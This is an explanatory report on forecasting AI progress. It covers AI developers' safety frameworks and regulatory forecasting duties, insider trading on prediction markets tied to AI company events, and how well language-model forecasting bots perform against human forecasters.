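Anthropic also withdrew its promise to pause, regardless of what its competitors were doing, whenever it lacked the required safeguards. It now promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic would need to forecast its rivals' progress to apply this rule. Schwarz recommended that companies use internal markets for this kind of question, and Anthropic had such a market in 2024, though there is no sign that it has used one here. The policy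 doesn't define "soon" or "clear evidence". The similar promise in OpenAI's Charter is more exact because its typical trigger includes a probability and a deadline.

Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that making the promise conditional broke commitments many people had relied on when making important decisions. The conditional promise makes forecasting more important. A developer that will stop when a test shows a warning sign needs only enough margin to cover the time between tests, while one that may keep training also needs to predict how capable its models will be by the time the safeguards are ready. Anthropic removed its forecasting step in the same policy that introduced the conditional promise.

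The new policy does require Anthropic to publish more. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for safety work, and in April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two of them, including starting several ambitious security projects. The goals are "not hard commitments", but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that Anthropic said falling short would "reflect poorly" on the company. Outsiders can check such goals more easily than private forecasts. However, the goals cover Anthropic's own actions and don't forecast how capable its models will become.

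The Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months, explain how dangerous Anthropic thinks its current models are and whether they have crossed a threshold. Anthropic must also compare its "current and future model capabilities" with those of competitors, but only when it considers the industry's overall risk high and partly justifies going ahead by citing the risk from other companies.

### OpenAI

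OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gave forecasting a larger role than Anthropic's first policy did. OpenAI promised to forecast how risks would develop "so that we can develop lead times on safety and security measures". Its Preparedness team would study how dangerous abilities grew with scale, warn of coming changes in risk and send a monthly report to an internal safety group, the company's leaders and the board.

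Forecasts could also trigger safeguards. OpenAI rated risks as low, medium, high or critical, and its rules applied if "we reach (or are forecasted to reach)" one of the top two levels. For example, it had to strengthen its security by the time a model became a high risk.

OpenAI illustrated this with an imaginary case in which staff discover a much better way of prompting a model. Their new projections show that the cybersecurity risk will become critical within six months, when the next model finishes training. The team requests an urgent review, and the safety group and the chief executive accept the evidence. OpenAI then responds to the forecast as it would to a failed test, by stopping training of the new model until it has enough safeguards.

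The framework didn't specify how likely a risk had to be before it counted as "forecasted". If the team thought there was a 30% chance of reaching the critical level within six months, one executive could argue that this didn't count as forecasted, while another could argue that 30% was too high to ignore. A probability threshold would have prevented this argument, though staff might then feel pressure to keep their estimates just below it.

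OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps some of these provisions. Models that "have reached or are forecasted to reach" the critical level still need extra safeguards during development. OpenAI can also assess a model partway through training if its forecasts justify it. The requirement for the high level now applies only once a model has reached it, although OpenAI says it will start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold. The main text no longer includes the section on forecasting or the monthly report. OpenAI does not appear to have published any forecasts from those reports.

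One of the new thresholds, for AI self-improvement, shows how requiring proof can delay action. Self-improvement becomes critical if OpenAI builds an AI research scientist better than any person, or if a new generation of models takes a fifth as long to develop as in 2024 and this pace continues for several months. OpenAI calls the second sign a "lagging indicator". If "several" means three, the company would have made as much progress as it would in 15 months at the 2024 rate before the indicator confirmed the change. OpenAI would need the first sign, or a forecast, to act sooner.

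### Google DeepMind

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind described "early warning evaluations" with a pass mark that "flags when a CCL may be reached before the evaluations are run again". A CCL, or critical capability level, is the company's term for a capability threshold. To set the pass mark, staff have to estimate how much a model could improve before its next test.

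Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of later refinements, with an "adequate safety buffer". The buffer would have to be larger than Anthropic's sixfold one, because a model that narrowly passed one test could be almost at the dangerous level by the next, leaving no time to react. A later version of the framework allows the company to test more often or lower the alarm threshold if faster progress makes the buffer too small. This is sensible, but it depends on someone noticing the faster progress in time.

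Google DeepMind (2025) kept the early-warning tests as the core of its third framework. In April 2026 it added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas. Under *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards when a risk is significant but not yet critical. With the lower thresholds, the company relies less on predicting exactly when a model will reach the higher ones.

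Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also allows for changes as the company learns more about the "projected capabilities" of future models, but this provision doesn't require it to publish the projections. Apart from the forecasts it commissioned for its 2024 research paper, the company seems to have published few predictions about when its models will reach dangerous levels of capability.

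### The European code

The most direct request for a forecast is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter is for developers of the most capable models, and Measure 1.1 sets out what their safety frameworks should contain.

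Each company divides risk into tiers, usually defined by what a model can do, and describes the safeguards it would need at each one. It must estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company may draw on surveys or combined forecasts produced with other developers. It must also explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

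A company could meet this requirement with a forecast that is almost impossible to get wrong, such as "between 2026 and 2032". Probabilities, such as 20% by the end of 2026 and 50% by the end of 2027, would be much more useful because the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, could compare them with what happened. It could also compare them with what chief executives tell investors and governments.

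The public may not be able to make that comparison. Companies give the AI Office their full frameworks but need to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to deal with the risks. They can leave out commercially sensitive details. It is unclear whether any company has published its estimate. Anthropic's July 2026 policy gives no dates for its thresholds, but Anthropic says it handles legal requirements beyond the policy in separate documents, so it may have given the AI Office an estimate in one of those.

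Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the forecasting measure, and Meta refused to sign.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't mention estimates of when a new tier will arrive. A company that ignores Measure 1.1 would therefore be departing from a voluntary code, and the Commission would have to show that it had also broken the Act. A company can be fined for giving misleading information in response to a formal request, but an honest forecast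 that turns out wrong isn't misleading.

The Act itself contains one small forecasting duty. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. Developers plan their computing power long before a training run, so the amount is much easier to predict than the finished model's capabilities.

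### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, what safeguards they use and how they manage risks from models used inside the company. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of those internal risks. The law doesn't require them to estimate when a model will reach that level or how likely this is. Legislators amended New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, to resemble California's law, and it doesn't appear to require these estimates either.

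California can still enforce a voluntary forecasting commitment, because SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework. If a company wrote that it would forecast a model's abilities before every training run, as Anthropic did in 2023, it could be fined for skipping a forecast. This makes written commitments more credible, but it also gives cautious developers a reason to leave them out. Anthropic keeps its SB 53 compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so California may not be able to enforce promises in the policy.

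## What happens when the public bets on AI companies and their staff know the answers?

Members of the public use Polymarket and Kalshi to bet on when OpenAI will release its next model, which company's model will rank highest and when a company will sell shares. Some employees know the answers in advance. OpenAI has dismissed one employee for using confidential information in these markets, and American prosecutors have charged a Google engineer over about $1.2 million in profits from bets on Google's search rankings. Insiders' bets can make prices more accurate, but probably mostly in the last days before an announcement, when the information is of little use for planning.

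### What people bet on

Many contracts concern release dates. In December 2025, Polymarket users could bet on whether OpenAI would release a new large language model by December 13. When an exchange offers several deadlines for the same release, the difference between two prices gives the estimated chance of a release between those deadlines. If a contract on a release by the end of November trades at 30 cents and one on a release by the end of December trades at 75 cents, traders put the chance of a December release at about 45%. Anyone can score that forecast in January.

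The resolution criteria have to define what counts as a release, because a developer may give a new model to a few business customers, then to paying subscribers, and weeks later to everyone. If the contract requires general access, a trader who correctly predicts when the model will be ready can still lose because the company limits the first launch. A contract on "GPT-7" may also pay nothing, however good OpenAI's next model is, if the company calls it something else. Marketing staff may know the name and launch date without knowing how well the model works.

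Polymarket also offers contracts on which company will have the best AI model at the end of a month. The winner is the company whose model ranks first on a public leaderboard at a set time. Visitors to the leaderboard's website compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer, and the site turns the votes into scores.

This rule makes the contract easy to settle, but the price can mislead people who don't know the rule. If Google's model scored 1,502 and OpenAI's scored 1,500, each with a margin of error of five points, the votes wouldn't show that either model was better, yet the Google contract would pay $1 and the OpenAI contract would pay nothing. If traders expected the order to stay the same, Google's price might be 90 cents, which would reflect their confidence that it would be first, not the size of its lead. OpenAI could also release a much better model an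 hour after the deadline without changing the result.

Other contracts cover company events, such as whether SpaceX will sell shares to the public. A company files its documents, sets its share price and starts trading on different days, so the contract has to specify which step counts. Bankers and lawyers working on the sale also know the schedule.

Dozens or hundreds of people may know a launch date in advance, whereas nobody knows the result of an election beforehand. If the market puts the chance of a release this week at 80%, readers can't tell from the price alone whether outsiders have read the same rumors or one engineer has seen the schedule.

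### Suspicious bets on OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025, two days before the deadline in the Polymarket contract. The Information reported that in the previous week a handful of accounts had bet on a release, and that four of them made a total of over $13,000. That averages about $3,250 per account, a small sum for most people who work at OpenAI. The account owners may have had inside information, but someone who followed rumors about the company could have made the same bet.

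In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee after investigating their activity on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reproduces much of the report. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had told staff that the employee "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". Wired described it as the first confirmed case of a large technology company firing someone for this. OpenAI did not name the employee or disclose the contracts or amounts involved, so outsiders can't tell whether the employee made any of the suspicious bets that others have found.

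Unusual Whales, a financial data company, has looked for insider trading in Polymarket's public trading records. Each account is a digital wallet with no name attached, but anyone can see what it bought and when. The company flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023, based on factors including the age of each account, its trading history and the size of the bet. The bets concerned events such as the release of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora.

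The largest known group of bets came in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in October 2025, when 13 new wallets bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. One person can open many wallets, so all 13 could belong to the same person.

These findings are suspicious but don't prove that anyone at OpenAI placed the bets. A tip from a journalist or a hint from the company could also attract new traders shortly before a launch. To judge how unusual the 13 wallets were, an investigator would need to know how many new wallets made similar bets and lost, and how many appeared in weeks when OpenAI launched nothing. Inside information would be a good explanation for 13 winners among 15 such wallets, but luck would better explain 13 among 200.

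One flagged bet shows how hard it can be to tell whether a bettor had inside information. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return. They made over $16,000 and never used the wallet to bet again. They might have known about the negotiations from inside the company, but the press had already reported that investors were trying to bring Altman back, so a well-informed reader could have reached the same conclusion.

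### The Google engineer

The authorities have published much more about Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for New York's Southern District announced charges of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering against him on May 27, 2026. Commodities fraud carries up to 10 years in prison, and the other two charges carry up to 20 each. The CFTC, the federal regulator that supervises Kalshi, sued him the same day. He could face fines and a permanent trading ban, according to DeFi Rate's *CFTC Sues Google Employee Over Alleged Insider Trading on Polymarket*. *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, describes the case as the first of its kind against an employee of a public company.

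Every December, Google publishes Year in Search, whose lists include the people who attracted the most interest that year. Prosecutors allege that Spagnuolo looked up the 2025 results with an internal tool marked "Google Confidential" and bet on them under the name AlphaRaccoon. Between October 15 and December 4, he allegedly risked about $2.75 million on roughly 25 outcomes.

Lee (2026), in *Google Engineer Peeked at Year in Search Then Monetized Inside Info*, quotes the four largest bets that the complaint describes in detail. All four were against an outcome. The last column is calculated from the stakes and average prices, before fees.

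| Bet | Stake | Average price | Profit if right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianca Censori will not be first | $937,688 | 85 cents | About $165,000 |
| Pope Leo XIV will not be first | $613,587 | 56 cents | About $482,000 |
| Donald Trump will not be first | $509,149 | 90 cents | About $57,000 |
| Donald Trump will not be in the top five | $171,612 | 66 cents | About $88,000 |

Together, these bets would have made about $793,000, or two-thirds of the alleged profit. All four outcomes were priced above 50%, although the complaint says the market had treated the outcomes he bet on as unlikely. A contract bought at 90 cents returns only 11% if it pays. Someone who was guessing would expect to lose the whole stake about one time in ten, but someone who already knew the answer could earn the 11% without that risk.

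A lucky guesser could have won all four bets, but Spagnuolo's other results are harder to explain by luck. He allegedly bet that D4vd, a singer whom few traders expected to win, would come first. Carlton Fields' *DOJ and CFTC Run New Routes to Pursue Insider Trading Case* counts at least 23 contracts and describes Spagnuolo's accuracy as nearly perfect. The prosecutors also say he traded shortly after using the internal tool, and that timing may be better evidence than his winnings.

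Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026) reports that Spagnuolo did not enter a plea at his first court appearance. A judge released him on a $2.25 million bond, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Engineer Charged With Insider Trading on Polymarket* (2026). Google has placed him on leave.

### Did he break the law?

The best-known insider trading rules apply to shares and similar investments. A Polymarket contract isn't a share, so the main charge relies on the Commodity Exchange Act, which covers contracts linked to goods such as oil and grain, and many other financial contracts. Commodity law allows more trading on private information. An oil company can generally use what it knows about its own production when it trades oil contracts, because the market exists partly to help such companies protect themselves against price changes.

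The prosecutors therefore need more than proof that Spagnuolo knew something other traders didn't. They accuse him of misappropriation, which means using someone else's information in breach of a duty to its owner. Google let him see the search data for his job, and he had certified that he understood its confidentiality rules. They allege that he defrauded Google by secretly using the data to bet, and on this theory they don't have to prove that he deceived the people who lost the bets.

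An OpenAI engineer who bet on a confidential launch date could face the same charge. The theory would be harder to apply if the company had allowed the bet, because the engineer would not have betrayed its trust.

On September 2, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case. They did not directly deny that he made money from Google's information, according to Wired's account of the motion, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). They argue that his bets were not "swaps", the type of financial contract the government says they were. If a bet on the most-searched person is a swap, they say, a charity raffle or a local table-tennis match could be one too.

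The lawyers also dispute that American law applies. Spagnuolo is an Italian citizen who was living in Zurich. Polymarket has its headquarters in New York, but a nominally Panamanian company runs its main market, which is closed to Americans. Finally, the lawyers argue that the information had no commercial value to Google.

The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion. But in October another judge in the same district ruled on similar arguments in the case of Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an American soldier. Prosecutors say he made more than $400,000 on Polymarket by using classified information about the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026) reports that Judge Margaret Garnett refused to dismiss the charges. She held that the Commodity Exchange Act covers misappropriation,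 but left it for the trial to decide whether his contracts were swaps.

Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026) explains that for this kind of contract to be a swap, the government has to prove it is "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". The government argued that an investor who owned Venezuelan debt could use a contract on Maduro's future to limit losses. Van Dyke replied that military and political events are not inherently economic.

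This test could be more difficult for prosecutors to meet in Spagnuolo's case. It's hard to think of a business that needs protection against Pope Leo topping a list of searches, although an advertiser or a publisher might have some interest in it. A contract on an AI release fits the definition much better. A small software company could lose customers when OpenAI launches a competing product. It could buy "yes" contracts on the launch to offset part of the loss. Prosecutors might fail to prove that Spagnuolo's bets were swaps and still succeed against someone who bet on a model's release date.

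The ruling helps them more on the value of the information. Wire fraud requires the defendant to have taken property, and Garnett decided that confidential plans count as property if they are valuable to the organization that holds them. The Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion about a private company in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), in which a *Wall Street Journal* reporter had leaked his columns before publication so that others could trade on them. Google's unpublished list is similar, since part of its value comes from Google publishing it first. A launch date would probably count as property for the same reason.

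Garnett's ruling does not bind other judges in her district, and a higher court may still change the law. Todd Phillips, an expert on financial regulation, told Wired that Spagnuolo's argument about swaps is basically the one states make when they try to regulate prediction markets as gambling, and that the Supreme Court will probably have to settle it. In November, Keely (2026) reported in *2nd Circ. Denies Kalshi, Coinbase Enforcement Shields* that a federal appeals court had refused to temporarily protect Kalshi's sports contracts from gambling regulators in New York and Connecticut. A decision that event contracts are ordinary bets would weaken the commodities charge against Spagnuolo, but the wire fraud charge doesn't depend on whether the contracts are swaps.

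Garnett set Van Dyke's trial for December 7 (Inner City Press, *For Soldier Indicted for Polymarket Trade on Maduro Capture Geragos Argues CIPA*, 2026). At a hearing six days earlier, she considered whether he could show the jury that other people had made similar bets. The defense wanted to use this as evidence that he didn't think he was breaking the law (Brush, *Judge In Maduro Raid Case Mulls If Other Wagers Relevant*, 2026). An employee accused of betting on a product launch might try the same defense, but it would be weaker if the employer had a clear written rule against such bets.

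### What employers forbid

OpenAI prohibits employees from using its confidential information "for personal gain, including in prediction markets". Google's general rules on confidential information seem to cover the same conduct. Mail.ru's *Сотрудника Google обвинили в торговле на Polymarket с использованием инсайдерской информации* reports that Google described the information Spagnuolo used as marketing material but called betting on it a serious violation of its policies. It is unclear whether Anthropic's rules mention prediction markets.

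The Information reported in December 2025 that more companies were extending their rules on share trading to cover these markets. Debevoise advises companies to check that their policies on insider trading, confidentiality and personal trading all cover them. A rule written for shares might tell employees not to trade before the company announces its profits, but knowing a launch date can be worth money on Polymarket even if the date has no noticeable effect on the share price. OpenAI's shares also don't trade on a stock exchange, so employees there might not think they have inside information.

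A rule against betting on confidential information is fair to employees, who can still bet on what they read in the news. But to enforce it, the company has to work out what each person knew and when. A ban on all bets on the company would be simpler to enforce, since an investigator would only have to prove that the employee placed a bet. It would be only a small restriction on staff, because few people need to bet on their employer.

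Even a complete ban on bets about the employer might miss some contracts. An employee who knows that OpenAI will release a much better model next week could bet that Google won't top the leaderboard at the end of the month. That contract doesn't mention OpenAI, but the employee could profit from it almost as much as from one that does. A good rule would therefore cover any contract whose outcome the company can affect, including those about competitors, and would also bar employees from passing tips to friends.

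The rule is harder to enforce than to write. A company can see which employees opened a confidential document and when, and compare those times with trades on Polymarket, but it still has to connect a wallet to a person. Kalshi is easier to police because it can identify its customers. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that in February 2026 Kalshi banned two people it accused of insider trading, including a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast.

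### Do insiders make the prices better?

If prediction markets are meant for finding out what will happen, it seems odd to exclude the people who know. Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, said in 2025 that he liked how the market "creates this financial incentive to divulge information". Companies that set up internal play-money markets also wanted their staff to reveal what they knew.

Insider trading can make a market much more accurate, but only briefly. Suppose a contract trades at 40% for 28 days, an insider pushes it to 90% for the last two days, and the event happens. The daily Brier score falls from 0.36 to 0.01 when the insider arrives, but the average over the month falls only from 0.36 to about 0.34. The suspicious wallets appeared in the last 40 hours before OpenAI's browser launch. By then, a competitor could do little except move its own announcement, and a government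 preparing for a new model would have gained less than two days.

An insider could reveal more useful information by betting earlier, for example months before a training run fails. But that leak could also hurt the company more, because a competitor could respond by hurrying its own model or approaching the company's customers. Developers also keep some plans secret for good reasons, such as giving outside testers time to look for dangerous abilities before anyone feels pressure to launch. If a company thinks the public would benefit from knowing a date, it can announce it.

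Insiders also take money from other traders. For each "no" contract on Pope Leo that Spagnuolo allegedly bought for about 56 cents, someone else held a "yes" contract at 44 cents that turned out to be worthless. Together, the people on the other side of these bets lost about $482,000 if they kept their contracts to the end. Some of them would have made the same bet against someone else and lost anyway. But against people who could also be wrong, they could have expected to lose much less over many such bets.

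This can eventually make the market less accurate. If traders expect to face OpenAI employees on every contract about OpenAI, it makes sense for them to stop trading or demand better odds. The price may then be very accurate in the last two days but much less accurate in the months before, because the outsiders who used to correct it have left. Coplan has called letting people have an edge in the market "a good thing". That is easier to defend when the edge comes from careful research, which other traders can also do.

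The most serious danger is that employees will change the outcome to win a bet. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a model is released by Friday trades at 90 cents, so a bet against it costs 10 cents. An engineer who puts $5,000 on a delay would collect $50,000 if the launch slipped to Monday, and could perhaps cause the delay by insisting on another round of checks. An engineer who had bet on a Friday release would have a reason not to report a safety problem found on Thursday, because delaying the release to fix it would lose the bet.

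None of the published accusations involves anyone delaying or hurrying a release, and most engineers can't change a launch date on their own. The stakes in the known OpenAI cases were small compared with what senior staff earn. But a company that relies on employees to report problems shouldn't let them own contracts that lose value when they report one. For AI developers, this seems a stronger reason to ban such bets than the risk of spoiling a surprise announcement.

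Insiders' reputation for knowing the answers also makes it easier to bluff other traders. A trader could open several new wallets and use each to buy the same contract. The wallets would look much like the group that Unusual Whales found before the browser launch, and the trader could sell at a profit to anyone who copied the purchases. Reporters who treat every sudden purchase as evidence of a leak would make this trick more effective.

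### Business ties with the exchanges

Some AI companies now help distribute prediction market prices. In June 2025, the social network X, which belongs to Musk's xAI, named Polymarket its official prediction market partner. In November 2025, Google announced that Google Finance, its site for market data, would include prices from Kalshi and Polymarket. Spagnuolo was allegedly betting on Polymarket that month.

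These arrangements bring prices on AI releases to a much larger audience, including investors who may never have visited a prediction market, though they don't suggest that either company approved of bets by its staff. If only a few people trade a contract, a bet of several thousand dollars might move its price from 40% to 70%, and a chatbot or finance page could then show the new figure as though many people had contributed to it. Showing how much money people have bet and the exact resolution criteria would help readers decide how seriously to take the price.

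The partnerships may also make the exchanges stricter about insider trading. Gizmodo suggests that inside information could help a platform attract attention at first but put off the corporate partners it wants later. Google and xAI both have unreleased models that people bet on, so an exchange that wants to keep them as partners has a commercial reason to stop their employees from trading on what they know.

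## Can the developers' own models do the forecasting?

An AI developer could also use its own language model to forecast, instead of traders or hired forecasters. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast barely better than someone who answers 50% to every question. By late 2026, the best programs built on newer models were about as accurate as very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. They are also much cheaper, so a developer could ask thousands of questions instead of dozens. But few of the test questions have been about AI, where both human and model forecasters have tended to underestimate progress.

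### How a language model makes a forecast

A language model's training data ends months before anyone uses the model, so a forecasting program, usually called a bot, first searches for recent news. It puts a summary of the news into a prompt that instructs the model to reason about the question and give a probability. Many bots do this several times, often with different models, and take the average or median.

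Metaculus publishes the prompt that its own bots use for yes/no questions. It contains the question, the resolution criteria, the news summary and the date. The model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to yes and one that leads to no. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

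Companies that specialize in forecasting use longer procedures. Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for information on each, discards old or irrelevant results and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews the reasoning and produces the final number. Schwarz, who built Gleangen at Google, co-founded a similar company called FutureSearch. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked its program whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The program read 16 websites within two minutes and gave a probability of 7% after five minutes.

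### How the answer can leak into a test

The quickest way to test a bot is to ask it about events that have already happened, but the answers may be in its model's training data. Researchers therefore need events that happened after the training data ends. Developers don't always publish that cutoff date, and a model may give the wrong date when asked.

Search is another source of leaks. Suppose a researcher asks whether a chief executive will resign by June and lets the bot read only articles dated before May. If a website updated one of those articles in July to call her "the former chief executive", the bot can read the answer there. A few leaks can distort a comparison. A bot with a Brier score of 0.20 without leaks would improve to about 0.18 if it found the answer to one question in ten.

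Asking about future events avoids both problems, but the researcher has to wait for the results. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, in the Hindustan Times, explains that bot builders still practice on old questions because they can wipe a bot's memory, change its instructions and run it again. This gives bots an advantage over people, who can't forget an outcome they already know, provided the old data doesn't contain the answers.

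### The early tests

Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, avoided leaks by entering GPT-4 in a live three-month Metaculus tournament. They scored it on 23 yes/no questions, such as whether an Indian spacecraft would land a rover on the Moon. They told GPT-4 to act as a superforecaster and gave it the background information from Metaculus. GPT-4 made only one forecast per question, so they compared it with the crowd's median at the end of the same day, before later news could help the human forecasters.

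GPT-4's Brier score was 0.20 and the crowd's was 0.07. The crowd was closer to the truth on 18 of the 23 questions. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, and the difference between that and GPT-4's score was small enough that it could have been chance. Schoenegger and Park suggest that models may do well on professional exams partly because they have already seen the answers, which they can't have done in a live tournament.

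In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) compared Google's PaLM 2 with the employees who bet on Gleangen. They learned from a colleague that PaLM 2's training data ended in July 2022, so they asked it for forecasts as of August 1, 2022, and compared these with the market's prices that day. The main comparison covered 78 open questions on subjects including COVID-19, finance and technology companies.

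| Forecaster | Brier score | Events that happened | Events that didn't | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleangen bettors | 0.133 | 0.259 | 0.090 | 0.175 |
| PaLM 2, simple prompt | 0.122 | 0.341 | 0.050 | 0.196 |
| PaLM 2, with news headlines | 0.124 | 0.335 | 0.055 | 0.195 |
| PaLM 2, average of several personas | 0.171 | 0.218 | 0.154 | 0.186 |

By the ordinary Brier score, PaLM 2 with a simple prompt beat the bettors. Most of the events didn't happen, so Pratt and colleagues suspected that PaLM 2 had scored well by giving everything a low probability. When they reworded each question to ask about the opposite outcome, PaLM 2's average probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to only 86%. They then gave the events that happened the same total weight in the score as those that didn't, which put the bettors ahead.

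That adjustment may understate PaLM 2's skill. Judging by the scores, about a quarter of the events happened, so a forecaster who said 25% every time would have scored about 0.19. PaLM 2 did much better than that, so it must have had some ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The equal weighting also penalizes a forecaster for knowing that most such events don't happen. The study is stronger evidence that PaLM 2's probabilities were inconsistent than that Google's employees were better forecasters.

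### Bots against the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Some of its questions come from prediction sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. A program uses databases to generate the rest, such as whether a share price will rise. Epoch AI notes that nobody knows the answers when the models make their forecasts.

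In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's was the best, and the list included entries from two frontier developers, xAI and Google DeepMind. If either developer's system were as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a shortfall as large as the one observed about one time in seven, so the results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't establish it.

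Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, so newer AI systems are being compared with a statistical estimate of how people would do now. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, which gives it a financial reason to doubt the result, but the Institute lists the same weakness and planned a new round with human forecasters for the fall of 2026.

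Another problem with the questions from prediction sites is that entrants can see the market price. Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 entrants did worse than the price they had been given. None was clearly better after allowing for the number of comparisons, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A program that just copied the price would therefore have ranked near the top, but a developer can't copy a price for a question that has no market.

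Metaculus runs tournaments that come closer to a fair contest. A team of ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, answers some of the same new questions as the bots, and the bots can't see the Pros' answers. Metaculus then compares the Pros with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores so far, where zero would mean equal accuracy and a negative number means the Pros were better:

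| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last two results are too close to show that the Pros were better than the bots. Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

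Metaculus also gives models from different developers the same prompt and news service. In the spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored highest, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2, although the differences were within the margin of error. None of these simple bots finished in the overall top ten. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that models with a standard prompt could overtake the Pros by mid-2027, so the specialized bots seem to be about a year ahead of that schedule.

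In September 2026, a bot won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open competition, for the first time. Jeffrey Liang built it in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Other bots came second and fifth. Hindustan Times doesn't give the bot's winning margin or name the language models Liang used.

The Cup is weaker evidence than the contest with the Pros. Its human entrants aren't necessarily the best forecasters, and it rewards those who stay close to the right answer for longest. A bot can update every forecast each morning, which most people don't have time to do. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting startup Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. He thinks the bots' main advantage is the amount of research they can do. Preseen's bot,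 for example, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another.

Some bots have also made money. One of Preseen's founders used AI to turn $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. This is consistent with Dominus's finding, because a trader can choose to bet only on the prices that look most wrong, while ForecastBench scores entrants on every question they answer. But people mostly hear about the traders who won, so one large return is weak evidence of how bots usually perform.

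### What cheap forecasts would change

A forecast from a group of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. FutureSearch charges a few dollars for a forecast and takes about ten minutes. At $5 each, a developer could buy 2,000 forecasts for $10,000. It could ask every day when each competitor will release its next model, whether a supplier will deliver chips on time, and how a regulator will decide.

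Schwarz had trouble persuading Google's employees to bet on his questions, but a bot can forecast without prizes, a subsidy or anyone to trade against. People may not even have to write the questions, since Toby Shevlane, co-founder of the forecasting startup Mantic, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced models can come up with their own. This might have helped Google in 2022, when the questions in its internal contest were about the company's own plans and not OpenAI's, though someone would still have had to notice the important forecast among thousands of others.

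A developer could also use bots to make the forecasts that safety policies have called for. A bot could predict each new model's score on every dangerous-capability test in advance, and staff could check the predictions a few months later. Anthropic's 2025 policy required only informal forecasts of this kind. With a few hundred scored predictions, the developer would know how large a safety margin to add.

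A developer that ran its own model on its own computers could keep the questions private and let the bot read schedules, test results and internal messages. How well this would work is unclear. Pratt and colleagues left out Gleangen's questions about Google's internal affairs because PaLM 2 had no access to the relevant documents. A bot would also miss information that nobody has written down. If an engineer knows that a project is late but hasn't told anyone, a market, unlike a bot, gives her a reason to reveal it.

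### Forecasting AI itself

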